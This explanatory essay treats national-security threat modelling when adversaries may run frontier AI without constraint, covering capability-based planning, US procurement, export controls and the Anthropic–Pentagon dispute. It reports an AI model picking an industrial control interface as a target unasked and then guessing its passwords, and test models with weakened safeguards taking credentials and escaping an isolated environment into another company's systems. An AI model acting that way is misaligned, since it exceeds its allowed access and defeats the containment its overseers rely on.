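# Threat modelling for national security when adversaries may run the most capable AI systems without political constraints

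## What a threat model is and what this one assumes

A threat model is a structured account of who might attack what, by which route, with which capabilities, and with what consequences. Programmers write threat models for single applications, and defence ministries write them for whole countries. A common definition, from the *threat modeling* entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack side and the defence side. The method is less settled than the definition. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016) offers draft guidance on protecting chosen data within a system, and NIST was still planning to finalise it in January 2025.

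A government that plans its security now needs a threat model that includes artificial intelligence. It has to make assumptions about which AI systems its adversaries will run and what will constrain them. A cautious planner may make the worst-case assumption that adversaries run systems as capable as any in existence, free of the legal, commercial and political limits that bind democratic governments and their suppliers. A government that accepts this assumption will spend money and write laws differently from one that thinks it exaggerated.

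### The parts of a threat model

The July 2026 attacks on water utilities illustrate the parts of a threat model. The *asset* is whatever the defender wants to keep safe, in this case clean water at pressure and the programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that open valves and run pumps. Defenders often have to guess who the *attacker* is. Here suspicion fell on groups linked to Iran, according to Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*. The *route* ran through controllers that anyone could reach from the internet, some of them over cellular modems that vendors or contractors had installed. CISA, the US cyber defence agency, said that intruders changed passwords to lock operators out and altered the devices' network addresses to disconnect them.

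The attack required modest *capability*. According to TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security*, which describes an investigation by the security firm Securin, the hackers exploited no conventional software flaw, yet more than 30 water systems in Minnesota lost control of equipment within two days. *Intent* is what the attacker wants from the access. The same access to a pumping station would serve a prankster, an extortionist, or a general who wants to cut a city's water supply on the first day of a war, and nobody can tell which by examining the controller.

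The last part is the *consequence*. The effects in the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) include flooding and loss of pressure, which could let untreated ground water seep into the pipes. Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* that some utilities told customers to boil their water and switched to manual operation. The extent of the damage depended partly on that switch, which is why NIST's definition includes the defence side. A utility that can run its pumps by hand suffers less from the same attacker using the same route. This part of the model is also easy to exaggerate by assuming the worst imaginable outcome. In *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, a newsletter piece based on official advisories, Hammer found no cyberattack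 that had delivered contaminated water to an American tap.

AI changes some of these parts but not others. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker compromised several Mexican government organisations with the help of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* covers the intrusion into a municipal water and drainage utility; Dragos sells industrial security, but it worked on the investigation and saw the recovered material. The attacker used the AI to write and refine a 17,000-line script. According to WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), the model also identified an interface to the industrial control system as a valuable target, although nobody had explicitly told it to look for one. It then tried likely passwords on that interface, but none worked, so the attacker's increased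 capability did not give access to the control system by this route.

Engineers call an AI model an *agent* when it carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line.

### Planning for what a rival can do, or for what it intends

Defence planners argued about capability and intent long before AI. In *Threat-based defence planning*, Borzillo, Dumas and colleagues name two main approaches. Threat-based planning starts from a particular enemy and a particular war, so it relies on a judgement of what that enemy intends. Capability-based planning starts from the means an adversary might have or acquire, whoever that adversary is.

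The Pentagon has alternated between threat-based and capability-based planning. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?* (2009), an editorial sympathetic to the capability school, dates threat-based planning from Robert McNamara's arrival in 1961 to 2001, when Donald Rumsfeld replaced it. Under Robert Gates, the department moved back towards planning for specific countries and present dangers. The editorial's best example is Dick Cheney's confirmation hearing as defence secretary in March 1989, where he and the senators discussed several threats but nobody mentioned Iraq. Seventeen months later Iraq invaded Kuwait, and Cheney fought the war with weapons, above all the F-117 stealth fighter, that a predecessor had started developing in the late 1970s without that war in mind.

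Critics of capability-based planning also had reasonable arguments. Ralph Peters, a retired army officer, compared it to buying flood insurance while the house burns, because soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan were short of resources while money went to high-end aircraft. General James Mattis suspected that voters would not pay for capabilities not tied to a particular enemy. Air & Space Forces Magazine settled for a mixture of capability-based and threat-based planning.

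Capability deserves more weight than intent because a planner who waits for evidence of hostile intent will start building defences too late. A coup, an election or a border crisis can turn a neutral state hostile in weeks, whereas an effective military capability can take decades to develop and field, according to Hall, Black and colleagues, writing on European military requirements for 2035. The first Columbia-class missile submarine, on which construction began in 2020, is due in 2031, and even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take ten years, according to Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*.

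But capability-based planning also has a weakness. It needs an estimate of what a rival will be able to do, and AI makes that harder to estimate. Generous and colleagues, who work at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, describe defence planning as depending on the pace of weapons programmes and the pace of science, and argue that AI will put the two out of step. Their clearest example is protein structure prediction, where accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14% to 32% between 1994 and 2016. An analyst extending that trend would have expected it to reach the accuracy of AlphaFold, the AI system that largely solved the problem, in the 2070s.

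A planner who cannot forecast a rival's ability can assume that the rival has the best available. This is why the assumption of unconstrained adversaries with top models is appealing. Peters's objection applies to it as well, since the water systems of July 2026 were already in trouble because of weak passwords and exposed equipment.

### What counts as the best model

An upper bound of this kind needs a definition of "best", and the field has no agreed one. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists common terminology among the things that AI security lacks. US law has begun to define its own term, "covered frontier model". Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 directs the National Security Agency and CISA to decide which models qualify, using classified tests of cyber ability. In more general usage, a *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given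 date, whether released or not. A *sub-frontier model* is clearly less capable than the best at the same date, usually because it is older, smaller or restricted.

Access matters as much as rank. *Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it without the developer's permission. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The weights of closed models are a target for theft, and the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted put a national strategy to deter such theft and sabotage at the top of their list by importance. (Several of the authors work for firms that sell AI security.)

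The research organisation Epoch AI combines each model's results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Four models from the first half of 2026 illustrate the categories.

| Model (developer) | Release in 2026 | Access | Score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, US) | 5 February | Developer's service | 155.6 | 152.3–163.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI, US) | 23 April | Developer's service | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 |
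| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, US) | 9 June | Developer's service | 161.0 | 158.2–169.2 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, China) | 16 June | Open weights | 152.7 | 149.0–159.7 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was clearly a frontier model when it was released; only GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released the same day, scored slightly higher. Eleven weeks later GPT-5.5 Pro scored almost six points higher than Opus 4.6, and by June Anthropic had released a model that scored more than five points higher. Opus 4.6 had gone from frontier to sub-frontier in about four months without changing. GLM-5.2 was sub-frontier at release. The ranges overlap, so the exact week in which a model stops being frontier is a matter of judgement. Since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI.

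GPT-4 led this index for roughly a year after March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with each lead lasting a median of about seven weeks. The leader also depends on the test. In November 2026, three US developers released flagship models within ten days. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on its own benchmark. "The frontier" is better understood as a small group of models than as a single winner, and the group may include models that no outsider has tested, such as an unreleased Google DeepMind mathematics system that Epoch AI's table lists without a score.

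A single index score gives a planner little idea of what an agent could do in an operation. The *time horizon* is a more concrete measure. It is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If a model finishes half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, its 50% time horizon is two hours, however long the model itself takes.

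### The two claims in the assumption

This threat model assumes that adversaries have frontier AI systems and that no political constraints limit how they use them. Either assumption can be false while the other is true. A criminal group with a downloaded open-weight model may be free of political constraints but some months behind the frontier. A spy with a false identity and a paid account on a frontier service has the best model available, but the developer monitors how it is used. A state could also have its own frontier model and limit its use for domestic reasons, so whether states do this has to be established with evidence.

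An *unconstrained adversary* is an attacker assumed to face no refusals by the model, no supplier's terms of use and no domestic legal or political check. Refusals are one of the *safeguards*, along with filters, account checks and monitoring, that a developer uses to limit misuse of its model. Developers can remove them from a model without removing its capabilities. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Anthropic sells it only to verified organisations, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). OpenAI also limits GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing, to approved security customers. An adversary that controls the weights of a comparable model can use it without anyone's approval.

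Terms of use are a contract that lets a supplier cut off a customer, including a government. Courts can stop a programme, the press can expose it, and procurement rules can delay it. Generous and colleagues say the US defence establishment could make little use of the strongest models in late 2025 because policy and procurement were slow and computing infrastructure was scarce. They contrast this with close ties between AI companies and the military in China. Their laboratory would gain from the investment they recommend, so the contrast needs checking against other evidence.

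Even the unconstrained adversary faces other limits. It needs chips to train a model, or even just to run many copies of one. It also needs money, though perhaps not much for a single operation. At Fable 5.2's listed price of $40 per million tokens of output (a token is a fragment of a word), a hundred million tokens cost $4,000. Skilled people are harder to find. In an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an intelligence veteran writes that defenders lack people able to direct the models, and an attacker must find such people too. Software can help to design a weapon, but somebody still has to obtain the materials and move them.

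Fear of retaliation is the least certain of the remaining limits because it deters only attackers who expect to get caught. Generous and colleagues worry that AI could make some attacks, including sophisticated cyber operations, very hard to trace. An adversary confident of staying anonymous would face fewer limits than the definition includes.

### Kinds of adversary

How far the two claims hold depends on who the adversary is. A *major rival state* can afford its own models and can wait. As Hammer recounts, US agencies reported in February 2024 that the Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had been inside American infrastructure networks, including water systems, for at least five years. The agencies said the hackers were preparing to disrupt those networks in a crisis. This illustrates the capability planner's argument, because the hackers had access years before any decision to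 use it.

A *smaller hostile state* has fewer chips and probably depends more on models that others have built. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), issued jointly with other agencies, concerns an adversary of this kind. The methods on record have been simple. From late 2023, a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard broke into at least 75 controllers of one make in the United States, in a campaign that exploited default or missing passwords.

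A *criminal group* wants money and will usually settle for an older model if it is profitable. On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that models capable of serious cyber exploitation were months from broad availability. The Cipher Brief article presents this as state-level capabilities passing to mid-tier criminals, though it acknowledges that outside experts saw no wholly novel threat. A *lone attacker* has the least money and help, and so perhaps the most to gain from a capable agent. Generous and colleagues judged in November 2025, before any model in the table above existed, that AI did not yet appear to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten the survival of a society.

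These categories of actor overlap in practice. The group that made a water tank overflow in Muleshoe, Texas, in January 2024 called itself the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, and researchers have linked it to Sandworm, a unit of the Russian state. The public record also consists largely of cyber operations against American targets, so it is a weak basis for conclusions about how any of these actors would use AI in a biological laboratory or on a battlefield.

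There are five competing views on how to plan under this assumption. Some hold that a democratic government must run the most capable systems itself, because otherwise it cannot know or match what an adversary can do with them. Others would keep firm legal limits on the government's own use, even against an opponent that has none. A third group would focus on keeping adversaries away from frontier models by controlling chips, weights and access. A fourth expects such controls only to delay adversaries, and wants to use that time to harden hospitals, utilities and software. Sceptics think the threat is overstated, since most attacks still succeed because basic security has been neglected. Much of the disagreement depends on three questions of fact: how far behind the frontier adversaries are, whether they are really unconstrained, and how much the newest model changes the outcome of an attack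 compared with one a few months older. A long lag strengthens the case for denying access and gives hardening time to work. Evidence that rivals face real restraints weakens the argument for loosening limits at home. If an older model serves an attacker nearly as well as a new one, then reaching the frontier first and keeping adversaries from it both matter less than how well targets are defended.

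## The case for running the most capable systems

The view that a democratic government must run the most capable AI itself rests on an argument about testing. A government that wants to know how safe its networks, codes and weapons are has to attack them, or get someone else to, and the answer is only as good as the attacker. In numbered steps the argument runs:

1. A defender must find a weakness in its own systems before an attacker does.
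2. A weaker model misses some weaknesses that a stronger model finds.
3. A defender that tests only with a weaker model will therefore think its systems safer than they are.
4. Nobody can estimate what a stronger model would have found without running one.

If all four hold, a government whose adversaries have frontier models cannot rely on less capable models to test its defences, even if those models are good enough for most of its office work.

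Finding a weakness early can prevent an attack. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives the example of Big Sleep, a Google agent that looks for software flaws. In July 2025 it found a critical flaw in the SQLite database engine that only attackers knew about, and the flaw was fixed before any of them had used it. But defenders also have to fix the weaknesses they find, and some, such as the water utilities' weak passwords, could be found without AI. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that frontier models already find flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

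Direct evidence also supports the claim that stronger models find more. In a joint British and American test in July 2026, the leading closed models ran code of their own choosing on an average of 20 of 41 browser-engine tasks, while the best open-weight model did so on none.

A security team that assumes a weaker model detects flaws as reliably as a stronger one will underestimate the remaining risk when the model finds nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that the team thinks a system has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw, and that its model would find such a flaw 90% of the time. If the model finds nothing, the team should lower its estimate to about 9%, which is the chance of a missed flaw (0.5 × 0.1) divided by the total chance of finding nothing (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5). But if the model would actually find the flaw only 40% of the time, the estimate should be about 38%.

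The team could avoid this mistake if it knew how weak its model was. To find out, it could plant flaws in a copy of the system and count how many the model finds, or run the model on old software whose flaws are now known. Both methods measure performance only on kinds of flaw that somebody already understands, so they can't give a detection rate for attacks that nobody has thought of. The argument therefore depends most heavily on its fourth premise.

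### The Los Alamos argument

Generous and colleagues make the fullest public case for that premise, and part of their case concerns forecasting. Besides protein structure prediction, the paper gives two examples, closer to weapons work, in which AI caused the pace of science to stop matching the pace of weapons programmes.

The most capable AI systems could speed up weapons development through faster simulation and the discovery of new materials. FourCastNet, an AI weather model, reportedly runs 45,000 times faster than traditional methods. Weather is a proxy here for the physics simulations behind much of modern weaponry. The fastest computers doubled in speed roughly every 18 months between 2010 and 2020. At that rate, a 45,000-fold gain takes about fifteen and a half doublings, or 23 years, so better hardware alone would not have delivered it until 2045. New materials matter for armour,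 stealth coatings and hypersonic missiles. Researchers had been finding about 2,500 new stable inorganic compounds a year. An AI system proposed nearly 400,000, which would have taken 160 years at the old rate.

These cases show that an analyst extrapolating from past progress can be wrong by decades. They are weaker evidence that a government needs the newest general-purpose model, because the gains came from specialised systems built around 2023. For general models, the paper argues instead from the consequences of failure.

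Six mathematicians looking for a faster way to factor large numbers, which would break widely used codes, might together produce one promising idea a year. If each earns $20,000 a month, that idea costs $1.44 million in salaries, and most such ideas fail. Generous and colleagues estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, or 30 cents per attempt, the agents would cost less per success even if each attempt were four million times less likely to succeed than one of the mathematicians' ideas. Generous and colleagues call this "scientific strip-mining", and they expect the advantage to pass from countries with the best experts to countries with the most computing power and energy.

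This calculation works only if checking an answer is also cheap. Factoring meets that condition, since anyone can test a new algorithm on a number whose factors they know. Most software exploits do too, because running one shows whether it works. The other proposed examples, shaped charges and methods for identifying undersea vehicles, are more doubtful because a design that looks good in simulation still has to work in metal or seawater. The argument is strongest for codes and computer networks and weaker for anything that needs a physical trial.

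When scientific progress depended on talented people and took years, a country could judge what a rival's scientists might achieve partly from the work of its own. Generous and colleagues think this is no longer possible. No theory predicts what 100,000 agents might discover on a supercomputer, and they conclude that "without trying ourselves it is not possible to know." They want an "AI Factory for Defense Science" at the US national laboratories, with enough computing power to run that many agents to look for threats and develop defences. They hope it would give warning between the creation of a powerful model and its spread to others, though they concede that this interval may be short.

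The paper acknowledges that it can cite no AI breakthrough that had put American military superiority at risk by November 2025. It argues that a rival would keep such a breakthrough secret. That is true, but it also means that a lack of evidence could never count against the paper's argument. The paper considers it a reasonable guess that adversaries already use agents to generate and evaluate tens of thousands of breakthroughs in military technology each week, or soon will, but it cites no source. Los Alamos funded the paper and stands to gain from its recommendation.

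Running a frontier model gives a government only a minimum estimate of what an adversary could discover, because a rival with more chips, different data or a better way of directing its agents might find things the government's own search missed. That estimate is still useful, since a government without such a model lacks even the minimum.

The argument supports giving a skilled team the best available model, a great deal of computing power and permission to attack the government's own systems. It does not support giving that model to ordinary staff such as logistics clerks, though American policy in 2026 has tried to do both.

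### What Washington ordered, and what arrived

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Under the heading "AI Model Parity", he told the department's digital and AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. A "Barrier Removal Board" would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not in statute. Officials also had until 8 July to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, so that a supplier's own policies could not forbid what the law allows. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude models are missing from the department's AI platform because of a dispute over such terms.

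The department had to accept, Hegseth wrote, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He gave no evidence for this ranking, and a later event counts against it. In July 2026, several OpenAI models were running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that the company believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the models obtained credentials, found an unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. They blame the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to seal the environment. But a government that wants to know what an unconstrained adversary could do has to run strong models in much the same way, with the refusals off and instructions to break in, and it first needs to take the time to isolate them very well.

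The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) extended the policy to the intelligence agencies and the rest of the national security establishment. In the memorandum, signed on 5 June, President Trump ordered them to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay". He set no number of days for this, so the 30-day target remains a rule for the Department of War alone. The main deadlines concern preparation:

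- Within 90 days, officials had to draw up a plan for access to advanced computing, including high-security facilities and a test range for national security uses. Congress still has to fund it.
- Within 120 days, by 3 October, the military and the intelligence agencies had to revise their procurement so as to take on new models quickly from several vendors and close the gap between what the public can use and what their own staff can use.

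Trump also told the director of national intelligence to give priority to collecting and analysing foreign AI technologies and their uses. This is another way to assess an adversary's capabilities for a threat model. Spies may learn which models a rival runs and on how many chips, which testing at home would not reveal, but they are less likely to learn what those models could be used to discover next.

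The memorandum came from a growing view inside the White House, described in Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), that the agencies were adopting frontier tools too slowly. Senator Elizabeth Warren worried that they were moving too fast and asked for hearings on whether the rush left Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. The memorandum requires testing and verification as well as speed, and Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* treats that requirement as a departure from the administration's earlier guidance.

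The department had not met the 30-day target by the end of August 2026, at least in the two cases where the dates are public. Both concern GenAI.mil, the platform that gives the department's three million staff access to commercial models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was added in April, eight weeks after commercial customers got it. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) quotes the head of Google's public-sector business presenting eight weeks as an achievement. Users had worked with a preview for several weeks before that, so Google came close to the target if the preview counts.

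OpenAI's record is worse. Work on a military version of ChatGPT began in February, and in June the company expected to deploy it in early July. It went live on 31 August. At launch it ran GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.6 promised "soon", according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reported that OpenAI had scheduled the public release of GPT-5.6 for 9 July, so the newest model was 53 days old and still not available to soldiers. GPT-5.5 Pro, also newer than the version they received, had been on sale for 130 days, since 23 April.

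Those 130 days are close to the average lag of open-weight models behind the best closed ones, so a criminal who downloads the best free model may be about as up to date as an American officer using ChatGPT at work. The officer could also use Gemini on the same platform, and the comparison doesn't measure capability on a particular task. Still, the US government's capabilities can lag behind its own industry's by as long as it hopes to hold adversaries back.

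The delay comes partly from preparation, which a former defence official called "arduous" in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Engineers have to find computing capacity, keep track of users and their security conditions, and assemble the data the model will use. While the Defense Information Systems Agency builds this environment, the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers might get in or the model might get out. Getting formal authority to operate can take up to two years under the existing process. According to ExecutiveGov, the Pentagon's AI chief said models may be out of date before anyone can use them. Some of this is paperwork that a board can waive, but the search for ways in and out is a safety measure, and the Hugging Face incident is a reason not to shorten it.

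GenAI.mil is also the easy case, because it was handling only unclassified work when ChatGPT became available on it, although Hegseth's strategy promised models at all classification levels. The department develops AI for classified networks and combat separately, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). The best-documented gain on GenAI.mil is clerical. Nine writers at an Army corps used it to produce an exercise order in six weeks, which normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months.

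The clearest public example of a model reaching a secret network is an old one, GPT-4. Microsoft spent 18 months putting it on a top-secret cloud with no internet connection, a project that included overhauling a supercomputer in Iowa. Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reported that the service went live in early May 2024. Work had begun in 2022, before GPT-4 came out, so the launch was just under 14 months behind the public release. GPT-4's year as the most capable model had already ended by then, and users had to wait longer still because the intelligence agencies had yet to test and accredit the service. Later models should take less time now that the infrastructure exists, though someone still has to move each new version onto the isolated network and test it again. If a 14-month delay recurred today, when a lead lasts a median of seven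 weeks, spies would get a model that about eight successors had overtaken.

The 30-day target does not fully answer the testing argument, because it is measured from public release, and restricted models such as Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber may never be released publicly. A department could meet the target every time and still test its networks with a weaker model than the best in existence. However, security testers may have better access than GenAI.mil users, since Executive Order 14409 encourages developers to submit powerful models for government review 30 days before release. The lag on GenAI.mil is therefore a poor guide to what American security testers can run, and there is no public figure for the testers' own lag.

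### States without a frontier developer

All this advice assumes that a government can get a frontier model, but most cannot be sure of it. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, according to figures collected by Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, and all fifty top-ranked models come from those two countries. Woodward and Rogoyski base their case on what happened in June 2026. Their paper is a draft that has not been peer reviewed, and its account of the order relies largely on law-firm briefings and policy commentary.

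On 12 June, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, requiring it to get a licence before supplying its Fable and Mythos models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including foreign nationals living and working legally in the United States. Someone had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, which exposed their ability to find unknown flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Customers using the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time, some in the middle of a task.

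The reversal began on 26 June, when a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, the more specialised model. International access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, with tighter safeguards, after a 19-day interruption.

No one has documented lasting damage from the nineteen days without one company's models, but the way access was cut off matters more. Legal commentators considered it the first use of export controls to block access to a running model, rather than shipments of chips or copies of weights. Until then, a foreigner's remote use of American software had not generally counted as an export. The Commerce Department published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. France's president said that European governments could not build on models that might be cut off overnight. A week before the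 first letter, Trump had ordered his agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system on which American forces depend, but his government then showed its allies that it could cut off their access.

Woodward and Rogoyski consider whether the June order was an aberration. Access returned within weeks, and American developers have good reason to lobby against a repeat because they earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. But Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse an instrument once it has worked, and they cite reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of the customers for their most advanced systems. One case cannot settle the question, but a security planner does not need it settled, because the order showed that access can be lost within days.

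A state in this position has three broad options. The costs below are Woodward and Rogoyski's, and they describe them as orders of magnitude.

| Option | What the state gets | Rough cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied access | Frontier models, run in the producer's country | Fees, plus any political conditions the producer attaches | An administrative order can end access within days |
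| Open-weight models on domestic machines | A model some months behind the frontier, with a wider gap on some cyber tasks | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for the infrastructure | Producers can stop releasing new models, though they cannot recall old ones |
| Domestic frontier development | In principle, a frontier model under national control | Billions of dollars, rising every year | The state falls behind, or loses its supply of foreign chips |

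Almost no country has the money, electricity and chips to develop a frontier model on its own. The cost of the final training run for such a model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and a large run should pass a billion dollars by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs three to five billion dollars and draws 130 to 180 megawatts, while Britain's Isambard-AI, the centrepiece of an ambitious national programme, draws about five megawatts. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put some $148 billion into AI since early 2024, but it still relies on American chips and has accepted American limits on its cooperation with China.

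A determined state can, however, build an older model cheaply. Better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which reduces it more than twentyfold over three years. A model that cost $50 million to train in 2023 would therefore cost a little over $2 million to match in 2026, before any saving from better chips. Such a model may be good enough for sorting logs, reviewing code or deciding which repairs to make first, but relying on a model behind the frontier carries the risk described in the testing argument.

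Open-weight models are the better fallback, and they may be enough against some adversaries, because criminal groups and small hostile states will often use the same models. A ministry that tests its networks with the model its attackers use can trust a clean result, provided its testers are as persistent and skilled as the attackers. Against a rival with a stronger model, a clean result could still give false assurance.

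Governments need to prepare the fallback in advance. Kimi K3, which the Chinese firm Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked accelerators. Few ministries have such a machine available. Political decisions could also restrict access to the models. That month, reports said that Washington was considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models, and Beijing could decide to keep its firms' next generation at home. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves and to own enough hardware to run them, since a hosting service can close as quickly as a developer's interface. They also recommend that governments regularly practise switching to the fallback.

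Most states can get a frontier model only through an ally, so they have to negotiate for access. Woodward and Rogoyski propose assurances like those that governments already use for energy and defence supplies, with published criteria for any restriction, prior consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies when access fails. The history of GPS suggests that such promises will not fully reassure anyone. The United States stopped degrading the civilian signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars between them on duplicating GPS. A country that cannot afford to train a frontier model has no such alternative.

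The paper also recommends two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries. The only two producer countries are the United States and China, so an American ally would have to pair an American service with a Chinese one. That may be tolerable for translation or tax forms, but it is hard to imagine a NATO member giving a Chinese service a map of the weaknesses in its power grid. A second American supplier would be subject to the same Commerce Department as the first.

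A state can learn what a frontier model can do without owning one or relying on it every day. Britain has no independent frontier developer, since Google's parent company owns DeepMind, which began in London. But Britain's AI Security Institute was a partner in the July 2026 test of Kimi K3, which compared it with the leading American models with the American models' system-level safeguards off. Giving a small team of testers that kind of access meets much of the need that Generous and colleagues describe, and it costs far less than a national model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that independent evaluation, including training the evaluators, costs tens of millions of dollars a year. An allied government could also ask for findings instead of access, so that its utilities receive the list of flaws and the repairs while the model stays in California. Anthropic already provides a form of direct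 access to companies and public bodies. Shortly before the June order, it extended early access to Mythos to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including water and healthcare providers, as Government Executive reported. Such arrangements still depend on the consent of American companies and, since June, of the Commerce Department.

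## The case for keeping limits on a government's own use

Some people accept that adversaries may run frontier models without political constraints but think a democratic government should still keep its own, for two reasons. The political reason is that limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons protect the kind of society that national security exists to defend. The practical reason is that a frontier model can act outside its orders, which makes it a danger to the government that runs it. Only the political reason would still apply if models were perfectly obedient.

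### What the limits protect

A rival's behaviour is a weaker reason to loosen limits on surveillance than on autonomous weapons. If another state watches all its citizens, that gives a democracy no added security reason to do the same. Mass surveillance might catch more foreign spies, but it would do that whatever the rival did at home. A rival's use of autonomous weapons does make restraint riskier, because drones that select their own targets may beat drones that wait for a person to approve each strike. But replacing soldiers with such weapons removes people who could refuse an unlawful order, which matters most if a government ever turns its forces on its own people.

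Existing law already forbids some government uses of AI, but Anthropic has argued that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that the law was not written to address. The price of the technology is one reason to take that argument seriously. Suppose an agency lawfully holds location records and public posts for a million people and wants a thousand-token summary of each person's day. At the $40 per million output tokens that Anthropic lists for Fable 5.2, the summaries would cost $40,000 a day, not counting the cost of feeding in the records. If a human analyst could write fifty a day, the same job would take 20,000 analysts, which no agency could afford, so legislators had little reason to forbid it.

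### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute over Claude is the main public test of whether such limits can last. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the defence department used the model. The department had not treated the limits as a danger. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

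In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon insisted that Anthropic drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January strategy extended that demand to all AI suppliers. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. It objected to autonomous warfare largely because it did not think Claude was reliable enough when a mistake could be so grave. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD radio reported. The disagreement was therefore more about whether a supplier could rule out these uses than about the uses themselves.

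On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier whose products might expose it to spying or sabotage. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated the company as both a danger to the armed forces and essential to them.

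Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation, which the Pentagon had never used against an American company (Quartz, 2026). NDTV's *In Setback For Anthropic, US Court Refuses To Overturn Pentagon Ban* reports that OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon that same day, and that Google and Microsoft followed some months later.

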